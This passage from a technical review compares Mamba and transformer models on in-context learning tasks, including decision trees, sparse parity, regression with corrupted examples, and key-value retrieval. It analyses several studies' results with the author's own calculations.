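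A linear rule captures only about 22% of a tree's mean square. The average of the leaves accounts for $1/16$ of the mean square, and the separate effects of single signs account for $1/4$. A linear rule captures only $2/\pi$ of the single-sign effects, because the tree's output depends only on the sign of a coordinate and not on its size. The rest of the function lies in combinations of two, three or four signs. These figures assume that no tree tests the same coordinate twice along one path. A model that had learned only linear regression would therefore do fairly well on the neural networks and badly on the trees.

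The results are consistent with this. Park and colleagues rate Mamba and the transformer as equal on neural networks, and Grazzi and colleagues found them comparable. On prompts longer than the 100 examples used in training, Mamba kept its accuracy on neural networks better than the transformer did, the reverse of the result for linear functions. Since so much of this class is linear, the tie is only weak evidence that the two are equally good at learning nonlinear functions.

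The two studies describe their decision tree results differently. Park and colleagues found that Mamba improved with more compute but stayed behind the transformer. Grazzi and colleagues call the architectures comparable on trees as well, although they note that two of their three transformer runs did substantially better than Mamba. Three runs of each are too few to show which is better, because if the architectures were equally good, the best two of the six runs would both be transformers one time in five by chance.

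Still, the two studies together suggest that the gap is likely real. Park and colleagues used a constant learning rate, which held Mamba back, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because most of the transformers that Grazzi and colleagues trained with a cosine schedule also outperformed Mamba.

A possible reason is that predicting a tree's output resembles looking up an earlier example. With 100 examples and 16 leaves, about six examples typically share a leaf with the query, and they all have the same output as the query. A model that can tell which coordinates matter only has to find one of these examples and copy its output. Softmax attention is better suited to this than a fixed-size hidden state. Park and colleagues also found that hybrid models, which combine attention and Mamba layers, learn trees as well as transformers do and better than Mamba does, as one would expect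 if attention supplies the lookup that Mamba is missing.

### Showing the intermediate steps in the prompt

Park and colleagues also tried a version of the neural-network task in which the prompt includes the network's intermediate results. The hidden function is a smaller ReLU network with 10 inputs and 8 hidden units. Each example consists of the input $x_i$, the hidden values $s_i$ and then the output $f(x_i)$. For the query, the model has to predict the hidden values and then use those predictions to predict the output. They call the task Chain-of-Thought-I/O, after the practice of having language models write out their reasoning.

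The extra information makes the problem much easier, because a learner can solve nine small regressions instead of inferring all 88 weights from the outputs alone. Each of the eight hidden units gives a regression with 10 unknown weights, and the output layer gives a linear regression with 8. A hidden unit is positive on about half of the examples, and each of those gives one exact equation for its weights. About 20 examples are therefore enough to find all the weights exactly, and the prompts held 101.

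Mamba and the transformer performed about equally well overall. Park and colleagues trained models with 3 layers of width 64, 6 layers of width 128 and 12 layers of width 256. Mamba was ahead in the smaller configurations, but the transformer overtook it as the models grew. Park and colleagues then kept the models at 6 layers and gave the hidden function 4, 8 or 16 hidden units. The transformer's performance hardly changed, but Mamba's depended strongly on the number of hidden units, and its advantage shrank as that number rose.

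The size of Mamba's hidden state does not clearly explain the difficulty. For each hidden unit, exact least squares needs two sums over the examples where that unit is positive. Together these sums contain 65 distinct numbers, so 16 units need 1,040. With the usual settings, a single Mamba block of width 128 stores 4,096 numbers, and the 6-layer model has twelve such blocks. The difficulty may lie in the computation, since more hidden units mean more regressions for the same layers to solve at once.

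### Kernel regression and dynamical systems

In *Probing In-Context Learning*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to two more classes of nonlinear functions. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer, the same transformer with FlashAttention (a faster implementation of attention), a 24-layer Mamba, and Hyena, which replaces attention with long convolutions and multiplicative gates. The paper appears to be an unreviewed student project from Berkeley (its code repository's name includes a course number), and most of its results are given as plots.

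The kernel regression functions tested are sums of 20 Gaussian bumps with random centres and heights, plus noise. Mamba did better than least squares on this class but still did not do well. The transformer was a weak baseline because its error fluctuated and sometimes rose above the error from always predicting zero. The task itself may explain these poor results, since most inputs in 20 dimensions are far from every bump. With the reported settings, the bumps contribute a variance of only about 0.008 to the output, compared with 0.01 from the noise, so even a perfect predictor would miss more than half of the variation.

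In the dynamical systems, each input is a fixed nonlinear function of the one before, $x_{t+1}=F(x_t)$, and the output is a linear function of $x_t$. Liu and colleagues report that Mamba excels on these systems and attribute this to its recurrence. This is plausible because the order of the examples carries information, unlike in ordinary regression.

But Liu and colleagues also report that their FlashAttention transformer learned kernel regression poorly and fluctuated more early in training than their standard transformer. FlashAttention computes the same function as standard attention with less memory traffic, so the two models should perform alike. Differences of that size can therefore arise without any difference in architecture, which is a reason for caution about the study's comparisons. Liu and colleagues also trained for only 50,000 to 100,000 steps, compared with 500,000 in the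 study by Park's group.

Theoretical work on Mamba now also covers nonlinear functions, for example in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025). But the largest reported difference between Mamba and Transformers is on a discrete class of functions.

### Sparse parity

The inputs here are vectors of 10 signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For each prompt the program picks two of the ten positions at random, and the output is the product of the signs at those positions:

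$$f(x) = x_a\, x_b .$$

The output is $+1$ if the two signs agree and $-1$ if they differ. There are only 45 possible functions, one for each pair of positions. A smaller version, with four positions and six possible pairs, shows how a learner can find the right function. Suppose the hidden pair is positions 1 and 3.

| Example input | Output | Pairs that fit all examples so far |
|---|---|---|
| $(+1,-1,+1,+1)$ | $+1$ | 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 4 |
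| $(+1,+1,-1,+1)$ | $-1$ | 1 and 3, 3 and 4 |
| $(-1,+1,+1,+1)$ | $-1$ | 1 and 3 |

The answer for the query $(-1,-1,-1,+1)$ is then $(-1)(-1)=+1$. A random example rules out each wrong pair with probability one half, so with ten positions, ten examples are usually enough to identify the right pair. Park and colleagues used prompts with 140 examples.

Linear methods cannot learn parity. In the small example, all three inputs have an inner product of zero with the query, so both least squares and one gradient step predict 0. In general, the average of $y\,x_c$ over random inputs is zero for every position $c$, including the two that matter, so no single position carries any information about the output. The linear share of the function is therefore 0%, compared with 82% for the neural networks and 22% for the trees.

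Park and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer of width 256 on parity for 500,000 steps, and it did no better than guessing. Transformers with up to 24 layers, widths up to 768 and up to a million training steps also failed. Mamba solved the task with as few as 2 layers (four Mamba blocks). S4-Mamba, which has Mamba's block structure but S4's fixed recurrence, did about as well as Mamba. Mamba's ability to learn parity therefore doesn't depend on selection, although selection had helped on neural networks and trees.

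### Recurrence, convolution and gating

Park and colleagues suggest that the sequential computation of recurrent models helps with parity. They also mention gating and the short convolution at the start of each Mamba block, but they leave the explanation open.

An earlier study, *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, provides a partial test. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained five architectures on the same parity task, also with 140 examples per prompt. They varied the depth from 1 to 16 layers and tuned the learning rate. The table compares their results with those of Park and colleagues.

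| Model | How it mixes tokens | Two-sign parity | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | softmax attention | 53.7% correct | Bhattamishra and colleagues |
| Hyena | long convolutions with gates | 52.0% | Bhattamishra and colleagues |
| LSTM | nonlinear recurrence with gates | 51.1% | Bhattamishra and colleagues |
| DSS | fixed linear recurrence, similar to S4 | 49.7% | Bhattamishra and colleagues |
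| RetNet | linear attention with decay | 48.7% | Bhattamishra and colleagues |
| S4-Mamba | fixed recurrence, short convolution, gate | solved | Park and colleagues |
| Mamba | selective recurrence, short convolution, gate | solved | Park and colleagues |

The LSTM and DSS are recurrent, but neither learned the task. Hyena has both convolutions and gates, and it also failed. So none of these parts is sufficient alone, at least with the training that Bhattamishra and colleagues used. Mamba's success must come from how its block combines them or from some difference in training.

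The 140 examples in a single prompt are enough to learn parity. When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained an ordinary feed-forward network on them by gradient descent, it got 100% right. Not all discrete functions were as hard as parity. Every architecture scored above 97% on conjunctions (functions such as "position 2 is on, position 7 is on and position 6 is off").

Park and colleagues also tested hybrid models. They put a single Mamba block in front of an ordinary transformer and removed the transformer's positional encoding. This model learned parity almost as efficiently as Mamba. Another hybrid alternated Mamba blocks with attention but did not start with one. It also learned parity, but much more slowly, even though it had more Mamba blocks. Adding an initial Mamba block to that hybrid produced a model they call MambaFormer, which learned parity as fast as Mamba. They measured speed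 as the median over five random starts.

The benefit therefore comes from having a Mamba block at the very beginning, where it can process the raw inputs before any attention layer does. However, the models with an initial Mamba block also had no positional encoding, which confounds the comparison. A transformer with neither positional encoding nor the Mamba block would have been a useful control.

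### Whether memory is the obstacle

According to mathematical results by Raz and others from 2016 and 2017, which Park and colleagues cite, any algorithm that learns parities needs either memory that grows faster than $d$, the number of positions, or a number of examples that grows faster than any polynomial in $d$. Park and colleagues find it puzzling that the transformer, which has the larger memory, is the one that fails.

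The bound describes how requirements grow with $d$, so it has little bearing on an experiment where $d$ is only 10. A learner could keep one bit for each of the 45 pairs and cross out those that an example contradicts. The number of pairs, $d(d-1)/2$, grows faster than $d$, as the bound requires, but 45 bits is tiny next to the 8,192 numbers in one Mamba block of width 256. Both architectures are far above the minimum, so the bound cannot explain why one of them fails.

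### Could a transformer represent the solution?

A direct construction shows that when a transformer fails at parity, it is much more likely that training did not find weights that solve the task than that no such weights exist. Park and colleagues suggest the opposite by describing parity as a task that transformers cannot perform.

The feed-forward part of a transformer layer can multiply two signs exactly with two ReLU units, since

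$$x_a x_b = \max(0,\,x_a+x_b) + \max(0,\,-x_a-x_b) - 1 .$$

If the signs agree, one of the two terms is 2 and the result is $+1$. If they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is $-1$. Ninety units are enough for all 45 pairs, and a layer of width 256 normally has 1,024. (GPT-2 uses a smoothed version of ReLU, which makes the products approximate.)

Write $\varphi(x)$ for the vector of the 45 products. Parity is a linear function of $\varphi(x)$, with a weight of 1 on the right pair and 0 on the others. An attention layer can then do what it does in linear regression and take one gradient step, which predicts the sign of

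$$\sum_{i} y_i\; \varphi(x_i)\cdot\varphi(x_{\text{query}}) .$$

With 139 examples, the right pair adds 139 to this sum in the direction of the correct answer. The 44 wrong pairs together add random noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{44\cdot 139}\approx 78$. The prediction is therefore correct about 96% of the time, and later layers could improve on it. As in linear regression, an earlier layer must first join each input to its output.

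Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on prompts that began with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples that fully identifies the function. Two examples are enough for a two-position parity over bits, such as one input with only the first relevant bit on and another with only the second. The transformers predicted the remaining examples perfectly. This task is easier than the original because the model can read the two positions from the examples instead of comparing 45 hypotheses. But it shows that a transformer can identify a parity function from its prompt and apply it to new inputs.

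Most other results on parity concern a different problem, in which a model learns one fixed parity function into its weights, so they can mislead here. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that when only 4 of 40 bits mattered, transformers learned the function in under 20,000 steps in more than 75 of 100 runs. When the function was the parity of all the bits, accuracy on new inputs stayed at 50%. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) mentions an earlier finding that transformers can easily represent parity but need large weights to do so, because the output is so sensitive to the input. The need for large weights is a serious obstacle when many bits matter, but a much smaller one when only two do.

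### Training on several tasks at once

The strongest evidence that training is the obstacle comes from *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors, Jongho Park and Jaewoong Cho, with the Mamba comparison. When a model trains on an in-context task, its loss often stays almost flat for a long time and then falls suddenly. Kim and colleagues measured how long this plateau lasts when a transformer trains on one task and on a mixture of tasks.

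The experiments used 10-dimensional inputs and prompts of 120 examples. The six tasks were two-sign parity, three-sign parity, and linear, sparse linear, quadratic and leaky-ReLU regression. The last uses a linear function with a bend in it. The batch size stayed fixed, so a model trained on all six tasks received a sixth as many parity prompts per step.

| Tasks trained together | Steps to leave the plateau, two-sign parity | Three-sign parity | Linear regression |
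|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000,000 | more than 1,000,000 | 35,600 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 60,300 | 13,800 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 1,900 |

The figures are averages over all combinations of tasks and three random starts. When trained on parity alone, the transformer failed to learn it in a million steps, as Park and colleagues had found. When trained on parity with five other tasks, the same architecture left the plateau after 2,300 steps, having processed fewer than 400 full batches' worth of parity prompts, and had learned parity by step 3,000. The result shows that transformers can learn sparse parity in context.

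Kim and colleagues also worked out that during the plateau, a model recognizes which kind of task the prompt contains but otherwise ignores the examples, and gives the best answer possible without them. For two-sign parity, this strategy is right 55% of the time averaged over all inputs, which is about the accuracy Kim and colleagues observed. It does better than chance because the input alone can make one answer more likely. If an input has five plus signs and five minus signs, 25 of the 45 pairs have unlike signs, so $-1$ is the better guess. If all ten signs are the same, the answer must be $+1$. The 53.7% accuracy that the transformer of Bhattamishra and colleagues reached is therefore not evidence that it had begun to learn from the examples.

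Training on several tasks also shortened the plateau for Mamba and Hyena. So Mamba and the transformer seem to differ on parity only in degree. Both start on a plateau, but of the two, only Mamba leaves it within the usual training time when trained on parity alone.

### What the initial Mamba block might contribute

It is only partly clear why the other tasks help. Kim and colleagues propose that all the tasks share some structure that is hard to learn, and that a model learns it faster from several tasks at once. To test this, they trained a model on one task until it left the plateau, then switched it to another task. The second plateau was shorter. Training first on retrieval, the task of returning the value paired with a given key, did not help much.

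This last result is relevant to the convolution hypothesis. Mamba could use its short convolution to join each input to the output that follows it. A transformer that has learned retrieval must already be able to connect neighbouring tokens, since the value comes right after its key. If joining tokens were the hard part of parity, training on retrieval should have shortened the plateau considerably.

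The gate offers another explanation, though also at most a partial one. It can multiply two coordinates of an input directly, while a transformer has to build the product from ReLU units. But the average of 26,500 steps for two tasks is so low that all five partner tasks must have worked, including linear regression, which doesn't require multiplying coordinates of the same input.

One conjecture that would explain both findings is that parity needs two abilities that reduce the loss only when combined. The model has to form products of signs and compare those products with the outputs across many examples. Until training produces both abilities, the loss gives it almost no guidance. Linear regression would teach the model to compare inputs with outputs across examples, and an initial Mamba block would make the products easy to form, so either would leave only one ability to learn. Hyena's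 result does not fit this conjecture well, since Hyena also has gates but failed when trained on parity alone.

A more direct test would add the parts of a Mamba block to a plain transformer one at a time and train each version on parity alone. One version would add only a short convolution before the first layer, another would add only a gate, and a third would only remove the positional encoding. If the gate alone shortened the plateau from over a million steps to about the length of Mamba's, multiplication would be the Mamba block's main contribution. If only the full block shortened it that much, the recurrence would matter after all.

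## Regression with corrupted examples

Selection mattered little for linear regression and parity, where every example is informative and a layer loses little by treating all tokens alike. It should help more when some pairs in the prompt are unrelated to the hidden function, because the model then has to recognize those pairs and exclude them from its estimate while still learning from the rest.

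### Fixed outliers and orthogonal outliers

Park and colleagues made two such tasks from ordinary linear regression in 20 dimensions. In both, each pair has a fixed probability of being replaced by an outlier.

In *many-outlier regression*, each pair has a 90% probability of being an outlier, and the outlier is always the same. Its input is a vector of twenty ones and its output is 1. Each prompt contains 512 pairs, of which about 51 are clean.

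In *orthogonal-outlier regression* the probability is 50%, a prompt holds 101 pairs, and the outliers vary. The program draws two random vectors and removes from each the part that lies along the true weights $w$. This leaves two vectors $u$ and $v$ orthogonal to $w$, and each outlier is a random combination of them:

$$x=\frac{a_x u+b_x v}{a_x^2+b_x^2},\qquad y=\frac{a_y u+b_y v}{a_x^2+b_x^2},$$

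where the four coefficients are standard normal draws. The true function would give 0 for such an input, since $w\cdot x=0$. The outlier's output is instead a full vector of 20 numbers, whereas a clean output is one number followed by 19 zeros.

The training loss excludes the outliers, so the models never have to predict an outlier's output. For testing, Park and colleagues put the outliers at fixed positions, nine before each clean pair in the many-outlier task and one in the orthogonal task, and measured the error at the 50th clean pair. By that point the prompt contains 49 clean examples, and 20 are enough to determine $w$, so a perfect method would make no error in either task.

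The fixed outliers damage a running sum much more than they damage a least-squares fit. Before the 50th clean pair, the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ receives about $49w$ from the clean examples and 450 copies of the all-ones vector from the outliers, so the outliers' part is typically about nine times as long. A model that accumulates such a sum would therefore benefit greatly from skipping the outliers. Least squares fitted to all the pairs would have an error of roughly 0.09, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The outliers all contribute the same equation, so they spoil this estimate in essentially one direction.

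### Results

On orthogonal outliers, Mamba did worse than the transformer at equal training compute, though much better than S4. On the fixed outliers Mamba did better than the transformer. Its lead was clearest when Park and colleagues tested the trained models on prompts with no outliers at all. (Their hybrid models learned both tasks well.)

Both gaps should be interpreted with some caution. The first version of the paper by Park and colleagues, from February 2024, rated Mamba and the transformer as equal on orthogonal outliers. The later version rates Mamba as worse, and it mentions fixed outlier positions in testing, which the first version did not. A gap that appears in only one version is probably modest.

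Prompts in the many-outlier task are 1,024 tokens long, well beyond the 232 tokens at which transformer and Mamba layers use equal compute. Park and colleagues trained models with 4 layers of width 256 and 6 layers of width 512. A transformer layer uses about 45% more multiplications than a Mamba layer at width 256 and about 24% more at width 512. Some of Mamba's lead at equal compute may therefore come from its layers using less compute rather than from better learning.

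The result on clean prompts is harder to explain this way. A recurrent layer that skips outliers has the same state whether or not the prompt contained any, so a clean prompt gives later layers nothing new to process. In softmax attention, every outlier adds to the denominator, so removing 450 of them changes all the other weights unless the outliers' weights were already close to zero.

However, Park and colleagues found that S4, which has no selection, also generalized well to clean prompts after training with the fixed outlier. A network can get a similar effect without selection because the operations between S4 layers can turn the one outlier token into a zero vector, and a fixed recurrence with little decay then barely changes the state. The advantage on clean prompts therefore seems to come from recurrence in general, and selection is one way to achieve it.

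### How the step size skips an outlier

In the simplest Mamba recurrence, the fraction $g_t$ of the state that a token replaces depends on the step size $\Delta_t=\log(1+e^{z_t})$, where $z_t = w_\Delta\cdot u_t+b_\Delta$. The old state shrinks by the factor $e^{-\Delta_t}$, which equals $1/(1+e^{z_t})$, so the fraction replaced is

$$g_t = 1-e^{-\Delta_t}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}=\sigma(z_t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A very negative $z_t$ gives a step size near zero, and the token then leaves the state almost unchanged.

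The all-ones outlier is easy to detect this way because its coordinates sum to 20, while those of a clean input sum to 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Suppose each entry of $w_\Delta$ is $-0.3$ and $b_\Delta=-4$. For the outlier, $z=-0.3\cdot 20-4=-10$ and $g$ is about 0.000045. For a clean input whose coordinates sum to 0, $z=-4$ and $g$ is about 0.018, which is about 400 times larger. After 450 outliers, the state would still retain 98% of its earlier content.

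This simple gate would weight the clean examples unequally, because their sums vary. A real Mamba block applies a nonlinear function to the token before computing the step size, so it can learn a sharper switch. The block also has to skip the outlier's output token, which looks like a clean output that happens to be 1. The short convolution at the start of the block can help, because it brings in the all-ones input from the previous token.

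### When the outlier is not fixed

Now suppose that the only sign of an outlier is that its input is orthogonal to $w$. A Mamba layer would need an estimate of $w$ to recognize the outlier, but it can only get one from clean examples. Early in the prompt it has no estimate, so it has to write every pair into the state or risk losing good ones, and it cannot easily remove an outlier later. A later layer could use a rough estimate of $w$ to filter the pairs a second time, but this uses some of the model's depth. An attention layer can still access every earlier token, so once the model has an estimate of $w$, the layer can give an early example a low weight at any later position.

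The transformer's better result on orthogonal outliers may not need this explanation, because the format of the outputs makes the task easier. An outlier has nonzero numbers in nineteen positions where a clean output has zeros, so a model can identify it immediately without knowing $w$. Park and colleagues mention this cue.

The linear gate above is not enough to use the cue. The coefficients $a_y$ and $b_y$ are as likely to be negative as positive, so $w_\Delta\cdot y$ is above zero as often as below it for any $w_\Delta$. The layer has to respond to the size of the extra coordinates and not their sign, which requires a nonlinear function. The cue also arrives only with the output, one token after the input, whereas the all-ones outlier can be detected at the input. Mamba's blocks contain what is needed to overcome both obstacles.

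The size of the outliers may also matter. When $a_x$ and $b_x$ are both small, the division makes the outlier very large. In roughly one in five prompts, at least one outlier has an input about ten or more times the normal size, and its output vector is typically about a hundred times as large as a clean output. Large Mamba models are prone to exploding gradients, so these extreme inputs might disrupt Mamba's training more than the transformer's.

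A cleaner test would give the orthogonal outliers a single number as output, padded with zeros, and limit their size. If Mamba then fell further behind, its difficulty would be with judging examples against an estimate of $w$. If the gap closed, the extreme values would more likely be the cause.

### What training a gated layer produces

The gate above uses weights chosen by hand. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary training can produce such a gate, though for classification with two labels rather than regression.

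Each input in their model is the sum of a relevant pattern, which decides the label, and a random amount of an irrelevant pattern. The patterns are vectors orthogonal to one another. A task is defined by two relevant patterns, one that means $+1$ and one that means $-1$. An outlier is an example whose input also includes a vector from a small set of outlier patterns. Its label is random in training but can follow any rule in testing, as in an attack where every review that mentions "James Bond" is labeled "positive". The query never contains an outlier pattern.

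Li and colleagues simplify Mamba to a single layer with $A=-1$ and put each input and its label in one token $p_i$. With the query as token $l+1$, the layer's output is

$$F=\sum_{i=1}^{l} G_i\; y_i\,(k_i\cdot q),\qquad G_i=g_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{l+1}(1-g_j),\qquad g_i=\sigma(w_g\cdot p_i),$$

where $k_i$ and $q$ are linear maps of the example and the query. Setting every $G_i$ to 1 leaves linear attention, which is the transformer in their comparison. The factor $G_i$ is the share of example $i$ that survives in the state. Take three examples, of which the middle one is an outlier, and ignore the query's own factor. If $g$ is 0.5 for all three, the weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the outlier counts for more than the first clean example. If the gate is 0 for the outlier, they are 0.25, 0 and 0.5.

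Training by stochastic gradient descent provably makes the linear attention part concentrate on examples that share the query's relevant pattern, and makes the gate's weight vector $w_g$ point against the outlier patterns. An outlier's weight therefore falls below one over a polynomial in the number of relevant patterns. The layer also favours recent examples, and the $j$-th closest clean example provably gets a weight of at least the order of $1/2^{\,j-1}$.

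The guarantee covers test outliers that did not appear in training, provided they are at least as large as the training outliers and their components along those outliers have a positive sum. A gate that is linear in the token needs a condition like this. Such a gate would not help against Park and colleagues' orthogonal outliers, whose directions change with every prompt and whose signs are random.

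### The tolerated share of outliers

Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of outliers in a test prompt and $p_a$ the fraction in training prompts. For Mamba the guarantee holds when

$$\alpha<\min\bigl(1,\;p_a\, l_{\text{train}}/l_{\text{test}}\bigr),$$

where the two lengths count the examples per prompt. Li and colleagues summarize this by saying that the tolerated fraction can approach 1. It amounts to a limit on the number of outliers, since the test prompt must contain fewer of them than a training prompt did on average. A model trained on clean prompts only has no guarantee at all. The test prompt also has to include enough clean examples, a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of relevant patterns.

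The guarantee for linear attention holds only when the fraction of outliers among the examples, $\alpha$, is below 1/2. The required prompt length grows with $\alpha/(0.5-\alpha)^2$, which is 40 when 40% of the examples are outliers and 4,900 when 49% are. The corresponding factor for Mamba, $1/(1-\alpha)$, stays below 2 over that range.

These are sufficient conditions, so they don't prove that linear attention fails when more than half the examples are outliers. Linear attention in effect takes a vote among the examples that match the query, so with flipped labels it predicts incorrectly if most of those examples carry the wrong label. If the outliers' labels are random, their votes cancel out on average, and a long enough prompt should let linear attention predict correctly even when outliers are in the majority.

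Mamba is robust but harder to train than linear attention. The bound on its number of training steps is larger by a factor proportional to the number of examples in a training prompt. It may also need larger batches, and the outliers in training must be neither too small nor too large. The longer training is probably due to the gate. Its weights add up to less than 1, while linear attention counts every example in full, so each training step changes Mamba's attention part less.

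### The experiments and softmax attention

Li and colleagues first tested one-layer models on artificial data with 20 examples per prompt. In training, 60% of the examples were outliers. Mamba's error stayed below 1% even when nearly 80% of the test examples were outliers, a higher share than the theory guarantees it can handle at these prompt lengths. Linear attention had a large error when more than half of the test examples were outliers, whether the outliers' labels were flipped, random or all the same.

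With three layers and half of the examples corrupted, the position of the outliers turned out to matter a great deal for Mamba.

| Position of the outliers | Mamba | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the query | 99.7% correct | 93.7% | 99.4% |
| Random | 99.7% | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| Closest to the query | 82.7% | 94.0% | 99.3% |

When the outliers are next to the query, all the clean examples are far back, where the gate gives them little weight. In the second half of training, Li and colleagues put the outliers closest to the query, which raised Mamba's accuracy on such prompts to 95.5%.

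Another test used movie reviews, with eight examples per prompt and the phrase "James Bond" inserted into three quarters of them. With these outliers at random positions, Mamba was 73.9% accurate and linear attention 70.0%. Mamba's lead shrank to about two points when the outliers were closest to the query.

The softmax column shows that the limit of one half does not carry over to ordinary transformers. With 80% outliers at random positions, softmax attention got 95.6% right, while linear attention fell to 67.8%. The exponential in softmax explains this difference well. In linear attention, an outlier pattern in the key can only add a fixed amount to the example's score, so it cannot cancel the score for every relevant pattern. In softmax attention, adding to the score multiplies the example's weight, so a large negative amount brings the weight close to zero for any example. Softmax can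 therefore suppress outliers much as Mamba's gate does, and it has no built-in preference for recent examples.

Li and colleagues cite the many-outlier result as agreeing with their theory, and describe it as Mamba outperforming linear transformers. But Park and colleagues used GPT-2-style transformers, which have softmax attention, so the theory does not explain why those transformers did worse.

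The learned gate does not carry over directly to regression either. In classification, a single clean example with the query's pattern gives the answer, so weights that halve with every step back do little harm. Such weights amount to an average over about three examples, but determining a linear function of 20 inputs takes 20 examples. To solve regression with many outliers, a Mamba must skip the outliers and forget the clean examples much more slowly. Li and colleagues outline an extension to linear regression in an appendix, with random outputs for the outliers, but do not carry out the proof.

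## The view that a fixed-size memory holds Mamba back: retrieval and hybrid models

Regression, even with outliers, only requires a model to keep a summary of the clean examples. When the keys and values are random, retrieval can't rely on such a summary, because the model may have to return the value of any key. Park and colleagues found Mamba much worse than transformers at this task and blame its fixed-size state, which they argue would run out of room given enough pairs. The order of the prompt also makes the task harder, since Mamba processes all the pairs before the query identifies the one to retrieve.

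### The retrieval task

Each prompt in Park and colleagues' test contains 32 key-value pairs, where the keys and values are random unit vectors. The prompt then repeats 4 or 16 of the keys as queries, and the model has to output the matching values. This is not in-context learning in the usual sense, because there is no function to infer. They included the test because earlier work had linked looking up pairs with the ability to learn in context.

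All the models had four layers, which for Mamba means eight blocks, and a width of 64 or 128. Park and colleagues trained them for 300,000 steps and kept the best of four learning rates. The first version of their paper gives these errors, with two hybrid models in the last rows:

| Model | 4 queries, width 64 | 4 queries, width 128 | 16 queries, width 64 | 16 queries, width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
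| Mamba | 0.864 | 0.164 | 0.723 | 0.150 |
| Transformer without positional encoding | $1.14\times10^{-3}$ | $8.66\times10^{-5}$ | $7.61\times10^{-5}$ | $5.55\times10^{-5}$ |
| Transformer with positional encoding | $5.17\times10^{-6}$ | $8.76\times10^{-7}$ | $3.99\times10^{-5}$ | $2.46\times10^{-7}$ |
| Mamba with one attention block | $1.99\times10^{-2}$ | $1.37\times10^{-2}$ | $1.54\times10^{-3}$ | $5.86\times10^{-5}$ |
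| MambaFormer | $7.30\times10^{-6}$ | $3.37\times10^{-6}$ | $1.03\times10^{-5}$ | $3.79\times10^{-7}$ |

Mamba's error is above 0.1 in all four cases in the table, as Park and colleagues state, but it varies widely among them. The errors appear to be squared distances summed over the coordinates, so always answering zero would score 1. (If they were averages over the 20 coordinates, answering zero would score 0.05, and every Mamba model would do far worse than that.) Answering with the average of all 32 values would score 0.97, and Mamba at width 64 is not much better than this. At width 128, it recovers about 85% of the squared length of the right value. If the error is spread evenly over the queries, its output has a cosine of about 0.92 with that value, which is nearly always enough to tell it from the other 31. The larger Mamba would then usually find the right pair but reproduce its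 value imprecisely.

The number of queries also matters, although the model has to store the same 32 pairs however many queries there are. Park and colleagues suggest that each query serves as a training example, so models learn more from prompts with 16 queries. They say that every model did better with 16, but at width 64 the transformer with positional encoding and MambaFormer both did slightly worse. Mamba's error fell at both widths, which a shortage of memory cannot explain.

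### Is the hidden state too small?

Mamba's state can be compared directly with what it has to store. A block doubles the width internally and keeps 16 numbers per channel.

| Content or store | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Sums needed for exact least squares in 20 dimensions | 230 |
| 32 pairs of 20-dimensional vectors | 1,280 |
| State of one Mamba block, width 64 | 2,048 |
| State of one Mamba block, width 128 | 4,096 |
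| States of all eight blocks, width 64 | 16,384 |
| States of all eight blocks, width 128 | 32,768 |

Retrieval requires storing over five times as many numbers as least squares, but even one block of the smaller Mamba has room for them. This assumes 20-dimensional vectors, the size Park and colleagues list for the task. The first version of their paper is ambiguous because it uses the same letter for vector size and model width. If the vectors had 64 or 128 dimensions, one block could hold only half of the pairs, though the eight blocks together would still have four times the room required.

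So in theory the state is large enough, and the simple form of the argument fails for this experiment. The argument would hold for a long enough prompt, because the number of pairs grows with the prompt while the state stays the same size.

### Overlapping addresses

Even when the state has enough room, the model must write pairs into it without mixing them up and then find the right one, which is harder in Mamba than the size of the state suggests. At each token, the block computes one vector of 16 numbers, $B_t$, and uses it in all channels to decide where to write. It reads with another vector of 16 numbers, $C_t$. These vectors act as addresses, and widening the model does not make them longer.

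Suppose the block stores each value $v_i$ under an address $b_i$ of length 1 and reads with the address of the requested key, $b_\ell$. The result is

$$\Bigl(\sum_i v_i b_i^{\top}\Bigr) b_\ell = v_\ell + \sum_{i\neq \ell} v_i\,(b_i\cdot b_\ell).$$

The second term disappears only if the addresses are perpendicular, and 16 dimensions allow at most 16 perpendicular addresses. In two dimensions, for example, a model might store $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ under $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Reading at the third address then gives $v_3+0.6\,v_1+0.8\,v_2$.

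With 32 random addresses in 16 dimensions, the 31 unwanted values add noise with an average squared length of $31/16$, or about 1.9, nearly twice that of the right value. Shrinking the output by the best factor reduces the error to 0.66. Even with the best possible stored matrix, the error of such a lookup would average at least $1-16/32=0.5$, because 16 columns cannot fit 32 independent values.

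The Mamba of width 128 did much better than 0.5, so it must do more than one plain lookup. It could divide the pairs among its blocks. It could also use spare channels, since a value fills only 20 of the 256 in each block. Earlier layers could multiply the value by features of the key and store the products in the other channels, which would effectively lengthen the address.

The Mamba of width 64 did worse than the plain lookup, although it too has enough room, possibly because keys and values look alike in this task. A block that stores every token under the token before it also stores each key under the previous value. These 31 extra entries raise the error of a plain lookup to about 0.79, between the two errors measured at this width. That figure is only a calculation, and nobody has checked whether the trained model stores the extra entries.

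Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* that trained Mamba models use this kind of lookup on discrete tokens. They describe a circuit in which the short convolution combines each token with the one before it, $B_t$ compresses the key, and $C_t$ compresses the query. When they translated a trained model's hidden state into vocabulary terms, they found a readable table of keys and values.

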